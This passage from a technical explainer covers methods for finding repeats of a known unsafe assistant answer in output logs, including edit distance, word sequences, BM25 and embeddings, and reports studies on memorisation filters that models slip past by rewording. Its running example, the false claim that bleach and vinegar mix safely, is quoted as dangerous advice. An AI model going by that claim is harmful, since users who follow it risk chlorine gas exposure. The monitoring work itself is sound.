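A program finds it by dynamic programming, which means solving small versions of the problem and building up from their answers. Let D[i, j] be the fewest edits that turn the first i words of the template into some stretch of the log ending at word j. Then

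D[i, j] = the smallest of
- D[i − 1, j − 1], plus 1 if template word i differs from log word j;
- D[i − 1, j] + 1, if the log leaves out template word i;
- D[i, j − 1] + 1, if log word j is an insertion.

D[i, 0] is i, and D[0, j] is 0 for every j so that a match can start anywhere in the log. The next table shows D for the four template words around the gap in sentence C, ignoring the rest of the sentence.

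| Template word | bleach | and | white | vinegar | to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bleach | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| and | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| vinegar | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| to | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The best path moves diagonally through "bleach" and "and", which adds nothing, then one step to the right for "white", which adds 1. The rest of the path is diagonal and adds nothing, so the answer is the 1 in the bottom right corner. For a real search, the program fills in 12 rows and flags every place where the number in the last row is within the limit.

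Edit distance requires 12 entries for each word of the log, which matches the number of comparisons in the direct matched-filter search, although each entry takes a little more work. A provider looking for one sentence therefore has little computational reason to avoid edit distance.

With long templates, allowing edits can take much more computation than allowing only mismatches. *Small space and streaming pattern matching with k edits* (2021) describes Hamming distance as generally easier to compute than edit distance, and the best running times support this. For a text of n words, a template of m words and a limit of k, Charalampopoulos and colleagues find all copies with at most k mismatches in roughly n + k²n/m steps, and all copies with at most k edits in roughly n + k⁴n/m. If the template is a 10,000-word transcript and the limit is 100, the formulas give about 2 steps per word of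 the log for mismatches and about 10,000 for edits. A method from the 1980s takes on the order of nk steps, which would reduce the figure for edits to about 100. Charalampopoulos and colleagues also point to evidence that no algorithm for edits can do much better than n + k²n/m.

An index can reduce the work here too. If a copy has at most k edits and the program cuts the template into k + 1 pieces, at least one piece must be intact, because each edit can damage only one piece. The program can look up exact matches for each piece in the index and calculate edit distances only around those matches. *A practical index for approximate dictionary matching with few mismatches* (2015) uses this idea to find words with one wrong letter, by cutting each word in two. Equal halves gave faster searches than unequal ones. Sentence C is especially easy to find because both halves are intact.

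There is some evidence that a search finds more near copies if it allows for insertions. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) took 100 passages of 100 tokens that each occurred about 1,000 times in a large collection of web text. On average, they found about 4,000 near copies of each passage within 14 edits but only about 3,000 within 20 replacements, even though 20 is the looser limit. They estimated these figures by scanning 5 per cent of the collection and scaling up the results. Some of the near copies came from Wikipedia articles about French communes, which have almost the same wording apart from the name and a few details. A name with more tokens shifts all the text after it. The figures are weak evidence of how often an assistant would add a word to a dangerous sentence, because the collection was training data and passages chosen because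 they recur 1,000 times may have unusually many near copies.

Edit distance treats all insertions alike, including ones that reverse the meaning. "You can never safely mix bleach and vinegar to make a stronger cleaner" is at distance 1 from the known unsafe output, the same as sentence C. The matched filter does worse here, since it scores this correct warning 10 and the dangerous sentence C only 6.

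Changing the word order can increase the distance a lot. "To make a stronger cleaner, you can safely mix bleach and vinegar" moves a five-word phrase to the front. The program matches the other seven words but counts the five missing from the end as edits, so the distance is 5. *Full-text and Keyword Indexes for String Searching* (2015) lists a variant that counts a swap of two neighbouring words as one edit instead of two. That would help with "You safely can mix", but not with a phrase that moves across the sentence.

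### Time warping for sound

Edit distance suits words, which either match or don't. For sound, dynamic time warping fills in a similar table, but it adds up the differences between values and lets one value match several in a row. For example, a template might be (1, 3, 2) and a recording of it at half speed (1, 1, 3, 3, 2, 2). No three neighbouring values in the recording equal the template, so a matched filter cannot fit it exactly at any lag. Time warping matches each template value to two values in the recording, so the total difference is 0.

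This corrects for a voice assistant that sometimes speaks more slowly, but not for a different voice. It can also stretch unrelated sounds until they match, so programs usually limit how far the two recordings may differ in timing. Searching a transcript is simpler than comparing the audio.

### Short word sequences

The last remedy ignores position. The program lists every run of, say, three neighbouring words in the template and counts how many also occur anywhere in an answer. The template has ten such runs. Sentence C lacks the two that cross the gap, "bleach and vinegar" and "and vinegar to", but contains the other eight. The version that begins "To make a stronger cleaner" also contains eight.

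This is the standard way to remove near-duplicates from training data. According to *FOLD* (2026), which presents a deduplication system, the sequences are typically three to five words long. The method is fast because a technique called MinHash reduces each document's set of sequences to a short signature, and a program then compares only documents with similar signatures. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a test on 13,197 real messages to chatbots. Exact matching caught 5.81 per cent as duplicates, and MinHash with three-word sequences caught 31.32 per cent. The messages came from users, not from an AI system, and the difference includes messages with replaced words as well as inserted ones.

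Settings that work for whole documents can fail for a single sentence. That test divided the number of shared sequences by the number of distinct sequences in the two texts combined, and required a score of at least 0.9. Sentence C and the template share 8 of 13 sequences, a score of 0.62. If the program compares the template with a whole 200-word answer, an answer containing an exact copy scores only 10 out of 198, or 0.05. A better measure is the share of the template's sequences that the answer contains, which is 100 per cent for an exact copy and 80 per cent for sentence C.

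*Wieszcz-XIX*, a collection of old Polish texts, shows how much the choice of measure matters. Its compilers removed documents that were at least 0.8 similar by the symmetric measure. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) reports that a later containment check still found about 6 per cent of 2,944 sampled documents to be at least half contained in the rest of the collection. Neither check can recognise two editions of a book with different spelling, because the editions share few exact sequences.

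Sequence length matters as well. With five-word sequences, sentence C keeps only four of eight. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using sequences of 13 tokens to find test questions in training data. The bleach sentence is barely that long, so any change to it could leave nothing to match.

Matching short sequences finds more copies but also more harmless text, because the sequences can come from anywhere in an answer. For example, the harmless sentence "You can safely mix dish soap and water to make a stronger cleaner, but never combine bleach and vinegar" contains six of the template's ten three-word sequences, while Sentence B contains seven.

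It therefore makes sense to use short sequences to find candidates and a stricter method to check them. The Beam developers remove duplicates from their training data this way. They delete exact copies, use MinHash to find likely near copies, and then check those with edit distance, which takes word order into account.

### Which changes each method tolerates

The next table compares the methods on the sentences above. High numbers mean a close match, except for edit distance, where low numbers do.

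| Change to the template | Matched filter (of 12) | Two halves, slack of 2 (of 12) | Edit distance | Three-word sequences kept (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence moves (A) | 12 | 12 | 0 | 10 |
| "white" inserted (C) | 6 | 12 | 1 | 8 |
| "household", "white" and "much" inserted | 4 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Asterisks around "bleach" left in | 7 | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| "vinegar and bleach" instead of "bleach and vinegar" | 10 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
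| "To make a stronger cleaner" moved to the front | 7 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| "never" inserted (a correct warning) | 10 | 10 | 1 | 8 |

Cleaning the text would make the row with asterisks match perfectly under every method. After that, an edit-distance limit of 3 finds all the dangerous versions except the one with the phrase moved to the front, and a search for answers with at least seven of the ten sequences finds that one. A provider could run both searches and send the combined results to reviewers, who would have to remove warnings like the one with "never". Both searches would still miss sentence E because it uses different words.

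## Rewording and what word matching misses

A search by words misses sentence E, and how much that matters depends on how closely an assistant repeats itself. The provider can find most recurrences by matching words if most of them look like sentences A and B, but hardly any if most look like sentence E.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the program running the model draws one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. Suppose that after "You can safely mix bleach and vinegar to", the model gives "make" a probability of 70 per cent, "get" 20 per cent and "create" 10 per cent. Of every ten answers that reach this point, about seven will continue like sentence A and two like sentence B.

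*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes sampling as a weighted random choice controlled by a setting called the temperature. Lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the more likely tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, the three probabilities above become about 91, 7 and 2 per cent, and at 0 the program always picks the most probable token.

Even small chances of a change add up over a long text. If each word has a 90 per cent chance of staying the same, a 12-word sentence repeats exactly 28 per cent of the time, but a 200-word answer repeats exactly less than once in a billion attempts. A change also affects what follows, because the model bases each new token on the text so far. An answer that opens with "For a tougher cleaning solution" already differs from the template's wording, and the rest of the sentence has to fit the new opening.

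Answers to the same prompt can differ even at a temperature of 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines, traces this mainly to servers processing several users' requests together. The number of requests in a batch affects the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds the results. A tiny rounding difference can decide which of two almost equally probable tokens the model outputs. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number and version of the processors can also change the text.

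Thinking Machines asked one large model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of 0. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times, but all 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". A provider that searched for exact copies of one whole answer would have found at most 78 of the 1,000, while one that used a 12-word template from the opening would have found them all.

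### How often whole answers repeat

*Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) reports the largest recent measurement of how often AI systems repeat an answer word for word. In July 2026 the researchers asked the public web versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 200 questions, 50 times each, with the location set to Germany and again with it set to the United States. This produced 60,000 answers, and they compared every pair of answers to the same question from the same system and country. Ignoring capitals and spacing, 0.062 per cent of Gemini's pairs were identical (about one in 1,600), compared with 0.046 per cent for ChatGPT and 0.009 per cent for Perplexity.

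These repeats were also concentrated in a few questions. The largest group of identical answers had 19 members, which makes 171 identical pairs. Gemini, the system with the most exact repeats, had only about 300 such pairs in total.

The content repeated far more often than the wording. The questions called for lists, and about 20 per cent of the pairs of answers containing lists named exactly the same items. When asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, Perplexity named the same three in all 100 answers. A provider that searched only for exact copies of a whole answer would miss nearly all repeats of a bad recommendation. The study doesn't show how often single sentences repeat, and ChatGPT searched the web for most of its answers, which may have added variation.

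A much smaller study, *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026), also found few exact repeats. Nicholson ran each prompt 20 or 30 times on two older models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. At a temperature of 0.7, almost 99 per cent of runs gave a new text. On average, about half of the different words in a pair of answers appeared in both. This measure ignores word order, so the answers may have matched at far fewer positions. At a temperature of 0, 24 per cent of runs gave a new text for GPT-4o mini and 9 per cent for Llama. A model that always gave the same answer would score 3 to 5 per cent, because its first answer counts as new.

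Short outputs are more likely to repeat. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that two Qwen models wrote the same nine words when asked for a motto for a self-help page. It also reports that one model's answers to the same prompt are usually close in meaning. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes how much this proves, because answers to the same prompt can look similar while expressing different ideas. But it also found that 80.5 per cent of 750 metaphors for time, collected from 15 models, involved a river.

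Together, these studies suggest that exact copies of long answers are rare, exact copies of short passages are more common, and the same content often reappears in different words. None of them measured how often an assistant repeats a particular unsafe sentence.

### How rewording lowers the detection rate

Sentence E shares the words "a", "bleach" and "vinegar" with the template. They appear in the opposite order, so no lag lines up more than one of them, and the best score is 1 out of 12. A threshold of 1 would flag sentence E, but in the chance model it would also flag about 11 per cent of all positions in the log.

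Weighting words by rarity doesn't help much with sentence E. Its best alignment with the template matches "bleach", which adds 19.8 bits, but the 11 mismatches subtract 36.5, for a total of about −17. Any sentence that mentions bleach can reach that score, including a warning never to drink it. Methods that allow for inserted words do no better, because sentence E is 11 edits from the template and shares no three-word sequence with it.

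Most recurrences will probably fall somewhere between sentences A and E. The earlier estimates for light and heavy edits assumed that each template word stays in place with probability 0.9 or 0.6. For any probability r, the detection rate at a threshold of 6 is

Σ C(12, j) r^j (1 − r)^(12 − j), summed over j = 6, …, 12.

The next table gives the results for several thresholds.

| Chance that a word stays in place (r) | Threshold 12 | Threshold 8 | Threshold 6 | Threshold 4 |
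|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1% | 72% | 96% | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 19% | 61% | 93% |
| 0.3 | almost none | 1% | 12% | 51% |

The search works well when recurrences keep about 70 per cent of the words, but its performance drops quickly below that. Lowering the threshold to 4 recovers about half of the recurrences at r = 0.3, but also causes thousands of chance alarms in a billion words and many more from stock phrases.

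The calculation assumes that words change independently, which is often wrong. Suppose half the recurrences are light edits with r = 0.9 and the other half are complete rewrites with r = 0.1. On average, half the words stay in place, but the search finds nearly all of the first group and almost none of the second. It therefore detects about 50 per cent of recurrences at a threshold of either 6 or 8, whereas the table gives 61 and 19 per cent for r = 0.5.

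The model also leaves out inserted words, which can halve the score even when all of the template's words are unchanged. It gives every word the same chance of changing, although a new version of the claim will probably keep "bleach" and "vinegar" and replace words like "make". And r doesn't measure whether the sentence is still dangerous, as sentence D shows.

A provider that collects repeated dangerous answers to plant in its log can also use them to estimate r. It should vary the wording of the question, since other users will have phrased it differently. In Nicholson's tests of GPT-4o mini at a temperature of 0, small changes to the prompt raised the share of different texts from 24 to 57 per cent.

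### The 2022 experiments on copied text

The closest published experiments concern filters that stop a model from reproducing training text it has memorised. Such copying can expose private information or infringe copyright. The filters compare new output with known text, much as a log search does.

An early example is the filter in Copilot, an AI programming assistant from the code-hosting company GitHub. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) describes an option to block suggestions of 150 or more characters that match public code, ignoring spaces. In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) found that Copilot could still reproduce well-known code with small changes. Some copies had different variable names (the labels programmers give to stored values), while others had different spelling, capitals or spacing. Changes in spacing should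 not have mattered, and the researchers suspected that Copilot had replaced tabs with spaces.

GitHub had not published the details of its filter, so Ippolito and colleagues built their own, MemFree, to study the problem. Before a model adds a token, MemFree checks whether the token would complete a ten-token sequence from the training text. If so, it rules out that token and the model uses another. MemFree stores the sequences in a Bloom filter, which never misses a stored sequence but occasionally reports one that isn't stored. The team stored only sequences that occurred at least ten times in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of training text. This took 1.6 gigabytes, while storing every sequence would take 40.5.

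In a test of MemFree, each GPT-Neo model received the first 50 tokens of each of 30,000 passages from the Pile, its training data, and wrote the next 50. The largest model reproduced the original continuation exactly for more than 12,000 passages without MemFree and for four with it. Those four occurred too rarely in the Pile for the Bloom filter to include them.

MemFree prevented almost all exact copying. But some of its outputs still closely resembled the original, because changing one token in every ten was enough to pass the filter. The models also added spelling errors, adjusted punctuation or wrote "&" for "and".

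To count near copies, the researchers used BLEU, a score developed for judging machine translation. It measures what share of a text's single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences also appear in a reference text, combines the four shares into a number between 0 and 1, and penalises texts shorter than the reference. The researchers counted any text scoring above 0.75 as a copy. When the models wrote without MemFree, they found up to twice as many copies this way as with exact matching, so an exact filter would have missed up to half of the copies.

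The same cut-off would work badly for a single sentence. If the program ignores punctuation, sentence B has a BLEU score of 0.73 against the template, sentence C has 0.76 and sentence D has 0.83. The search would flag the correct warning and miss the dangerous copy that says "get". Sentence D scores higher than B because its changed word is near the beginning and breaks fewer word sequences. In a 50-word passage, one changed word in the middle would lower the score only to about 0.95. Sentence E scores 0 because it shares no two-word sequence with the template.

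Ippolito and colleagues warn that their measure may count too many copies as well as too few. A person might not regard every text scoring above 0.75 as a copy, so a filter with that cut-off could raise many false alarms. Even exact matching can raise false alarms if the sequences are short. The researchers checked reference summaries of US bills against MemFree's Bloom filter, and 89 per cent contained at least one ten-token sequence that the filter would have blocked. Some of these sequences were names of laws.

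The experiments are better evidence about exact matching than about matched filters. If a model replaces one token in every ten and the others stay in position, a 50-token template still scores 45, well above any threshold a provider is likely to choose for text of that length. Changes in spelling and spacing are harder for the filter to handle because they can alter the number of tokens and misalign everything after them. Renaming a variable is harder still because it changes every occurrence of the name.

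### Filters and near copies since 2022

GitHub (2023) later announced a version of its filter that shows where matching code appears and under which licences, so that programmers can decide whether to use it. According to GitHub's current documentation, Copilot compares a suggestion and about 150 characters of surrounding code with an index of all public repositories on GitHub. Depending on the user's settings, it discards a matching suggestion or shows it with a reference to the source. Some Copilot products cannot block matches and only show references.

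Matches typically occur in fewer than 1 per cent of suggestions. GitHub refreshes the index every few months, so the search may miss newer code. A provider using an old index of its log could also miss last week's answers, which may be the most urgent to check.

Newer research tools try to join the surviving pieces of a copy. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025) describes BloomScrub, which looks up every 25-character sequence of an output in a Bloom filter and merges overlapping matches into longer quotations. If its filter contained the bleach template, it would find a 41-character quotation in sentence B, two quotations in sentence C (one on each side of "white"), a 58-character quotation in the harmless sentence D, and none in sentence E. *FindMyText* (Olsen, Lison and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that finds near copies of a passage in a large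 collection by using chains of matching fingerprints, which are short codes for pieces of text. The method outperformed the alternatives in the paper's tests.

Recent studies confirm that exact matching misses many copies. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave models the first 50 tokens of passages from their training text. They counted a passage as recoverable if they estimated at least a 0.1 per cent chance that the model would write the next 50 tokens, either exactly or with at most five edits. For OLMo 2 32B and a sample of Wikipedia text, 1.42 per cent of passages were recoverable exactly and 2.57 per cent were recoverable with up to five edits. The second figure is 1.8 times the first, close to the largest gap that Ippolito and colleagues found.

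The gap was much wider for some individual passages. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 2 70B on *The Great Gatsby* and found 1,606 passages that were recoverable only with edits. In one, where the edit was an extra space after a dash, the model had a 78 per cent chance of writing a near copy but less than a 0.1 per cent chance of writing the exact text. Cleaning the text before matching would restore this match, but it wouldn't help with a changed word.

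Their results also roughly indicate the detection rate of an exact search. For the typical recoverable *Gatsby* passage and the smallest Llama 2 model, exact copies made up about 28 per cent of the total probability of copies within five edits, so an exact search would find roughly a quarter of those copies. For the smallest OLMo 2 model and Wikipedia text, the typical figure was 0.03 per cent. These rates vary too much between models and texts for a provider to assume that one applies to its own assistant.

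Commercial models can also produce near copies, sometimes very long ones. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered 76.8 per cent of one novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 per cent from Grok 3, both released in 2025. Most of their experiments, however, recovered 10 per cent of a book or less.

### How far the comparison goes

These experiments suggest that searching a log for exact copies of a text can badly undercount how often a model reproduced it, because the model often makes small changes. The undercount will differ for unsafe outputs, because the copying has a different cause.

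A model that reproduces a novel has memorised the wording during training. The assistant may have composed the bleach sentence on the spot, in which case only similar questions and its habits of phrasing would lead it to use the same words again. Recurrences of unsafe advice may therefore vary more than copies of training text. They may vary less if the sentence comes from a web page that appeared many times in the training data. No published study shows which is more common.

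A log search can also use slower, more thorough matching than these filters. MemFree and Copilot have to compare each new output with an enormous collection of text in a fraction of a second, which favours exact matching of short pieces. A provider searching for a single template can compute the full match count or edit distance at every position and have people review the near misses.

MemFree's results are most relevant if the provider has already tried to fix the problem. Suppose that after the complaint it blocks the exact bleach sentence, and the assistant rewords the sentence whenever it would have used it. A later search for exact copies will find none, even if users still receive the same advice with "get" in place of "make". The provider could easily mistake the empty result for proof that the fix worked, so it should search for near copies and paraphrases before telling anyone that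 the advice has stopped.

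## Comparing meaning instead of words

Sentence E repeats the dangerous advice but matches the template at only one position, so a word search with a workable threshold misses it. A provider can still compare a template with every stretch of the log, using numbers that represent each passage's meaning instead of its words.

### From match counts to cosine similarity

The new encoding uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. An embedding model, a neural network trained on many related texts, produces them. *MOLDCAST* (Banerjee and Usbeck, 2026), a paper on finding passages that contradict each other, uses a model that produces 768 numbers per passage.

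The program embeds the template once, which gives a list t. It then embeds each window of the log, which gives a list x, and computes the cosine similarity:

cos(t, x) = t·x / (√(t·t) × √(x·x)).

This is the same normalised correlation that corrected for loud stretches, applied to embeddings instead of raw values. Suppose each embedding had only three numbers: (2, 1, 2) for the template, (1, 2, 2) for sentence E and (2, −2, 1) for a remark about sponges. Each embedding has an energy of 9. The products with the template's numbers add up to 8 for sentence E and 4 for the remark about sponges. Dividing by 9 gives similarities of 0.89 and 0.44, so a threshold of 0.8 would flag only sentence E.

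The model reduces each passage to one list of numbers before the comparison, so the words of sentence E no longer have to line up with the template's. An extra word such as "white" changes the list a little instead of halving the score. A model trained on several languages may also match a translation of the template.

Comparing meaning gives the provider less detail about each match. A match count shows which words agree, while a high cosine similarity shows only that the window as a whole resembles the template. This loss may matter little for heavily reworded text. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026), the plan for a series of competitions on plagiarism and authorship, points out that the exact boundaries of a copied passage mean less as paraphrasing increases.

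The score is also hard to check. Unlike the count of 11 matching words in sentence B, a window's score of 0.83 can't be worked out by hand. A regulator would need the same version of the embedding model to reproduce the search.

There is also no simple way to calculate how often unrelated text will score highly by chance. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) reports similarity scores for pairs of sentences that people had rated as having little or nothing in common. The scores were between 0.2 and 0.8 for most models, and between 0.6 and 1 for the E5 family. A score of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret until the provider has measured how harmless text scores with the same model.

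Embedding the log takes more computing than counting words, because a neural network has to process all of it, but the provider only has to do this once. If the million-answer log has about 13 million sentences, their embeddings take up roughly 40 gigabytes. Comparing a new template with all of them takes about 10 billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds.

### How much text to embed at once

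If the program embeds a whole 200-word answer, the embedding will mostly reflect the remarks about sponges and rinsing. A small but important change in a long passage can have little effect on the embedding. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) describes two long sentences about grant funding that differ by two unimportant words and have a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98.

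Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Under Contradiction*, found the same weakness in a much larger test. They took documents that supported a claim and edited them to support the opposite, leaving the rest of the text alone. They then searched for each topic and checked whether the original or the edited document scored higher. When the edit changed less than 2 per cent of the characters, two recent embedding models preferred the original 58 and 56 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing. The typical difference in score was 0.01 or less. Their queries described a topic and did not state the claim, so the test differs from a search with a known sentence. It still shows how little a small edit moves the embedding of a long document.

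A single sentence is a sensible window for the bleach template, but an assistant can also spread the claim over two sentences: "Bleach and vinegar are both good cleaners. You can safely mix them." The second sentence doesn't name either chemical. Embedding each pair of neighbouring sentences as well would catch this, although it gives harmless text more chances to score highly.

### BM25

BM25 is an older scoring method that many search engines use. It counts the words that a window shares with the template, gives rare words more weight, and ignores their order. Its formula is

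score = Σ log(N/n) × f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + bL/M)), summed over the template's words.

N is the number of windows in the log, and n is the number that contain the word. The standard version adds a small correction to the ratio N/n. The word occurs f times in the window being scored, L is the length of that window in words, and M is the average window length. The setting k controls how much repeated words raise the score, and b controls how much long windows lower it. If a word occurs once in a window of average length, the fraction equals 1 and the word adds log(N/n) to the score.

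With 12-word windows, base-2 logarithms and the word frequencies assumed earlier, each common word in the template adds 3.1 points. "Bleach" adds 16.3, and each of the other five words adds 13.0. The next table gives the scores without the small adjustments for length.

| Sentence | BM25 score |
|---|---|
| A (exact copy) | 100.3 |
| C ("white" inserted) | 100.3 |
| To make a stronger cleaner, you can safely mix bleach and vinegar. | 100.3 |
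| B ("get" replaces "make") | 97.2 |
| D (correct warning with "can't") | 97.2 |
| You can safely mix vinegar and water to make a gentle cleaner. | 70.9 |
| Never mix bleach with vinegar. | 42.4 |
| E (new wording and order) | 32.5 |

BM25 can handle inserted words and changed word order, which the matched filter handles badly. It still relies on shared words, so it ranks sentence E below a harmless tip and a plain warning. Sentence E would score above most of the log, since few windows mention both bleach and vinegar, but a reviewer would have to read a long way down the list to reach it.

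### The retrieval experiments of 2023

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) ran the closest large test of searching an AI system's stored outputs by meaning, in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. Their aim was to establish whether a given text came from a particular company's model, rather than to find repeats of an unsafe output. They proposed that the company store every output, compare the text with all of them, and flag it if the highest similarity exceeded a threshold. To test this, they had another language model reword stored outputs and measured how many of the reworded texts the search could trace.

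One scoring method tested was the cosine similarity between embeddings from a model called P-SP. The other used BM25 to find the closest stored output and then measured how many words it shared with the text being checked. Each method used a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of human-written texts.

With 15 million stored outputs, the BM25 version detected 97.3 per cent of paraphrases in a collection based on books and 80.4 per cent in one based on Wikipedia. With one million outputs, the rate had been 1 percentage point higher for the books and almost 10 points higher for Wikipedia. A search took about a second on a laptop-class processor.

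BM25 also beat the embeddings. In a test with 3,000 long answers from GPT-2 XL, it detected 97.8 per cent of the most heavily reworded ones, against 87.7 per cent for P-SP. A reworded answer of 300 tokens probably keeps many of the original's names and technical terms, and BM25 gives those the most weight.

Short texts were much harder to detect. When the researchers cut the reworded texts to 20 tokens, BM25 detected fewer than 25 per cent of them, and its performance improved with length until about 50 tokens. The bleach sentence is shorter than 20 tokens. A provider that compares it with single sentences may do better than these figures suggest, because Krishna and colleagues compared short pieces with much longer outputs. However, a 12-word template is still unlikely to reach a detection rate of 97 per cent.

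### Newer retrieval results

BM25 won in 2023, but embeddings do better on some tasks. *Data Curation and Model Souping* (2026) compares the two approaches on MS MARCO, a standard test of finding the web passage that answers a question. A small embedding model scored 0.379 and a well-tuned BM25 scored 0.188, on a scale where 1 means that the right passage always comes first. This task favours embeddings because questions often share few words with their answers, just as sentence E shares few words with the template.

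Embeddings have done well on reworded text too. In the 2025 PAN competition, entrants had to find paragraphs that a language model had paraphrased from other documents. According to *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (2025), Linq, an embedding model built for search, outperformed all four submissions. The organisers later judged the task fairly easy to solve with simple embedding similarity and not very realistic. For 2026, they had four language models rewrite scientific text and asked entrants to find the sources. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that six teams made 26 submissions and clearly beat the organisers' baselines.

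This suggests searching with both BM25 and embeddings. Krishna and colleagues note that the most effective retrieval systems combine embeddings with word overlap. For the bleach sentence, BM25 would find the near copies, and embeddings would have a better chance of finding sentence E. Embeddings help even more when a template has no rare words. For example, "You do not need to tell anyone about this" could recur as "Let's keep this between the two of us", and a word search would not connect the two.

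### Harmless answers on the same subject

The 1 per cent false-alarm rate in the 2023 experiments is the share of human texts that resembled at least one of the 15 million stored outputs closely enough to be flagged. The rate per comparison is much lower, at about one false match in 1.5 billion, if a wrongly flagged text usually matches only one output. A provider searching 15 million outputs for one template would then expect almost no false alarms.

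That would hold only if the provider's harmless outputs were no more similar to the template than the stored outputs were to human writing. They are probably much more similar, because the same assistant wrote both the harmless outputs and the template, often in reply to the same questions and with the same habits of phrasing.

One of Krishna and colleagues' own tests gives some evidence for this. They added two other models' answers to the same questions to the stored outputs, which tripled the collection to 9,000. Detection of GPT-2 XL's reworded answers fell from 87.7 to 75.4 per cent with embeddings, but only from 97.8 to 95.2 per cent with BM25. The extra answers probably raised the threshold by giving human texts more chances of a close match. Detection of GPT-3.5's answers with embeddings hardly changed, so the effect depended on the model.

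The reassessment of the "Artificial Hivemind" by Schaeffer and colleagues is more worrying for a provider. They compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, and 20 to 32 per cent of the pairs had a similarity above 0.8. If the assistant has given 1,000 harmless answers to the question that produced the bleach sentence, a threshold of 0.8 might flag 200 to 320 of them. The true number could be quite different, since the study's prompts were open-ended and the provider would compare single sentences.

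The provider should therefore set the threshold using its own assistant's harmless answers about cleaning products. A threshold set using human text or a random sample of the log would probably be too low.

### Would the warning outrank the reworded danger?

Sentence D, the correct warning, keeps 11 of the template's 12 words, and sentence E keeps three. A perfect measure of meaning would rank E far above D, but current embeddings will probably rank D higher.

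Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested nine configurations of embedding models on 20 original sentences. For each original, Frias compared a reversal, which changed only a word or two, with a faithful restatement in new words. In all 180 comparisons, the reversal was closer to the original than the restatement was. On average, the reversals shared about 72 per cent of their words with the original and the restatements about 6 per cent, counting each distinct word in the two texts once. By the same measure, D shares 85 per cent with the template and E shares 14 per cent.

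The main cause is the difference in wording, although the models do respond to negation to some extent. When Frias compared reversals and restatements with equal word overlap, the reversals usually moved the embedding further. In that comparison, the two strongest configurations scored the restatement higher than the reversal in 79 to 90 per cent of randomly chosen pairs. The samples were small, with ten pairs of each kind per task.

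Banerjee and Usbeck's results fit this explanation. They took pairs of Wikipedia sentences in which an edit had changed a fact, lightly reworded both sentences by translating them into German and back, and used each reworded sentence as a query. Cosine similarity ranked the contradicting sentence above the agreeing one for only 1.2 per cent of queries. Most of the edits changed a number, and only 1 per cent added or removed a negation. Still, an embedding search may well rank sentence B above sentence D, which word matching cannot do because the two tie.

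Cao's results fall in between. People rated "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" as nearly equivalent to the original sentence, "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Yet eight of nine models placed a negation of the original closer to it than the paraphrase, and the ninth placed the two equally close. Across all pairs rated nearly equivalent, the paraphrase was closer than the negation about 77 per cent of the time. For looser paraphrases, it was closer about half the time.

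Even if the ranking were correct, the provider would still need a threshold. In Frias's tests, the best thresholds for texts with similar wording and texts with different wording differed by 0.11 to 0.56. A threshold low enough to catch sentence E would therefore also catch sentence D and many other warnings.

Frias also examined a deployed safeguard meant to raise an alarm if rewriting an instruction changed its meaning. It caught none of 56 edits that did so. One edit changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96, but the alarm was set to go off only below 0.60. The safeguard's scores were least reliable for edits that weakened obligations or changed quantities.

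Changed quantities are a particular problem for medical advice. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) reports that for 19 of 24 models, the similarity between two numbers depended more on how alike they looked in writing than on how close they were in value. A search for "Take 500 mg" might therefore treat "Take 50 mg" as a close match, although the dose is a tenth as large.

### Separating warnings from repeats

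Developers can train embedding models to react more strongly to negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes doing this with examples of negation and hedging written by a language model. In *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) trained four models to separate sentences that differ by a negation or by who does what to whom. But general search performance fell by 8 to 9 per cent in three of the models and by 40 per cent in the fourth, and the models still didn't separate all such sentences reliably. An embedding has to represent both the subject of a passage and its exact claim in one list of numbers, and there is a trade-off between the two.

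Cao leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the score instead. The method gives more weight to the embedding entries that best distinguish paraphrases from negations in a set of examples. Like whitening, it reweights the entries in the correlation, but it learns the weights from labelled sentences.

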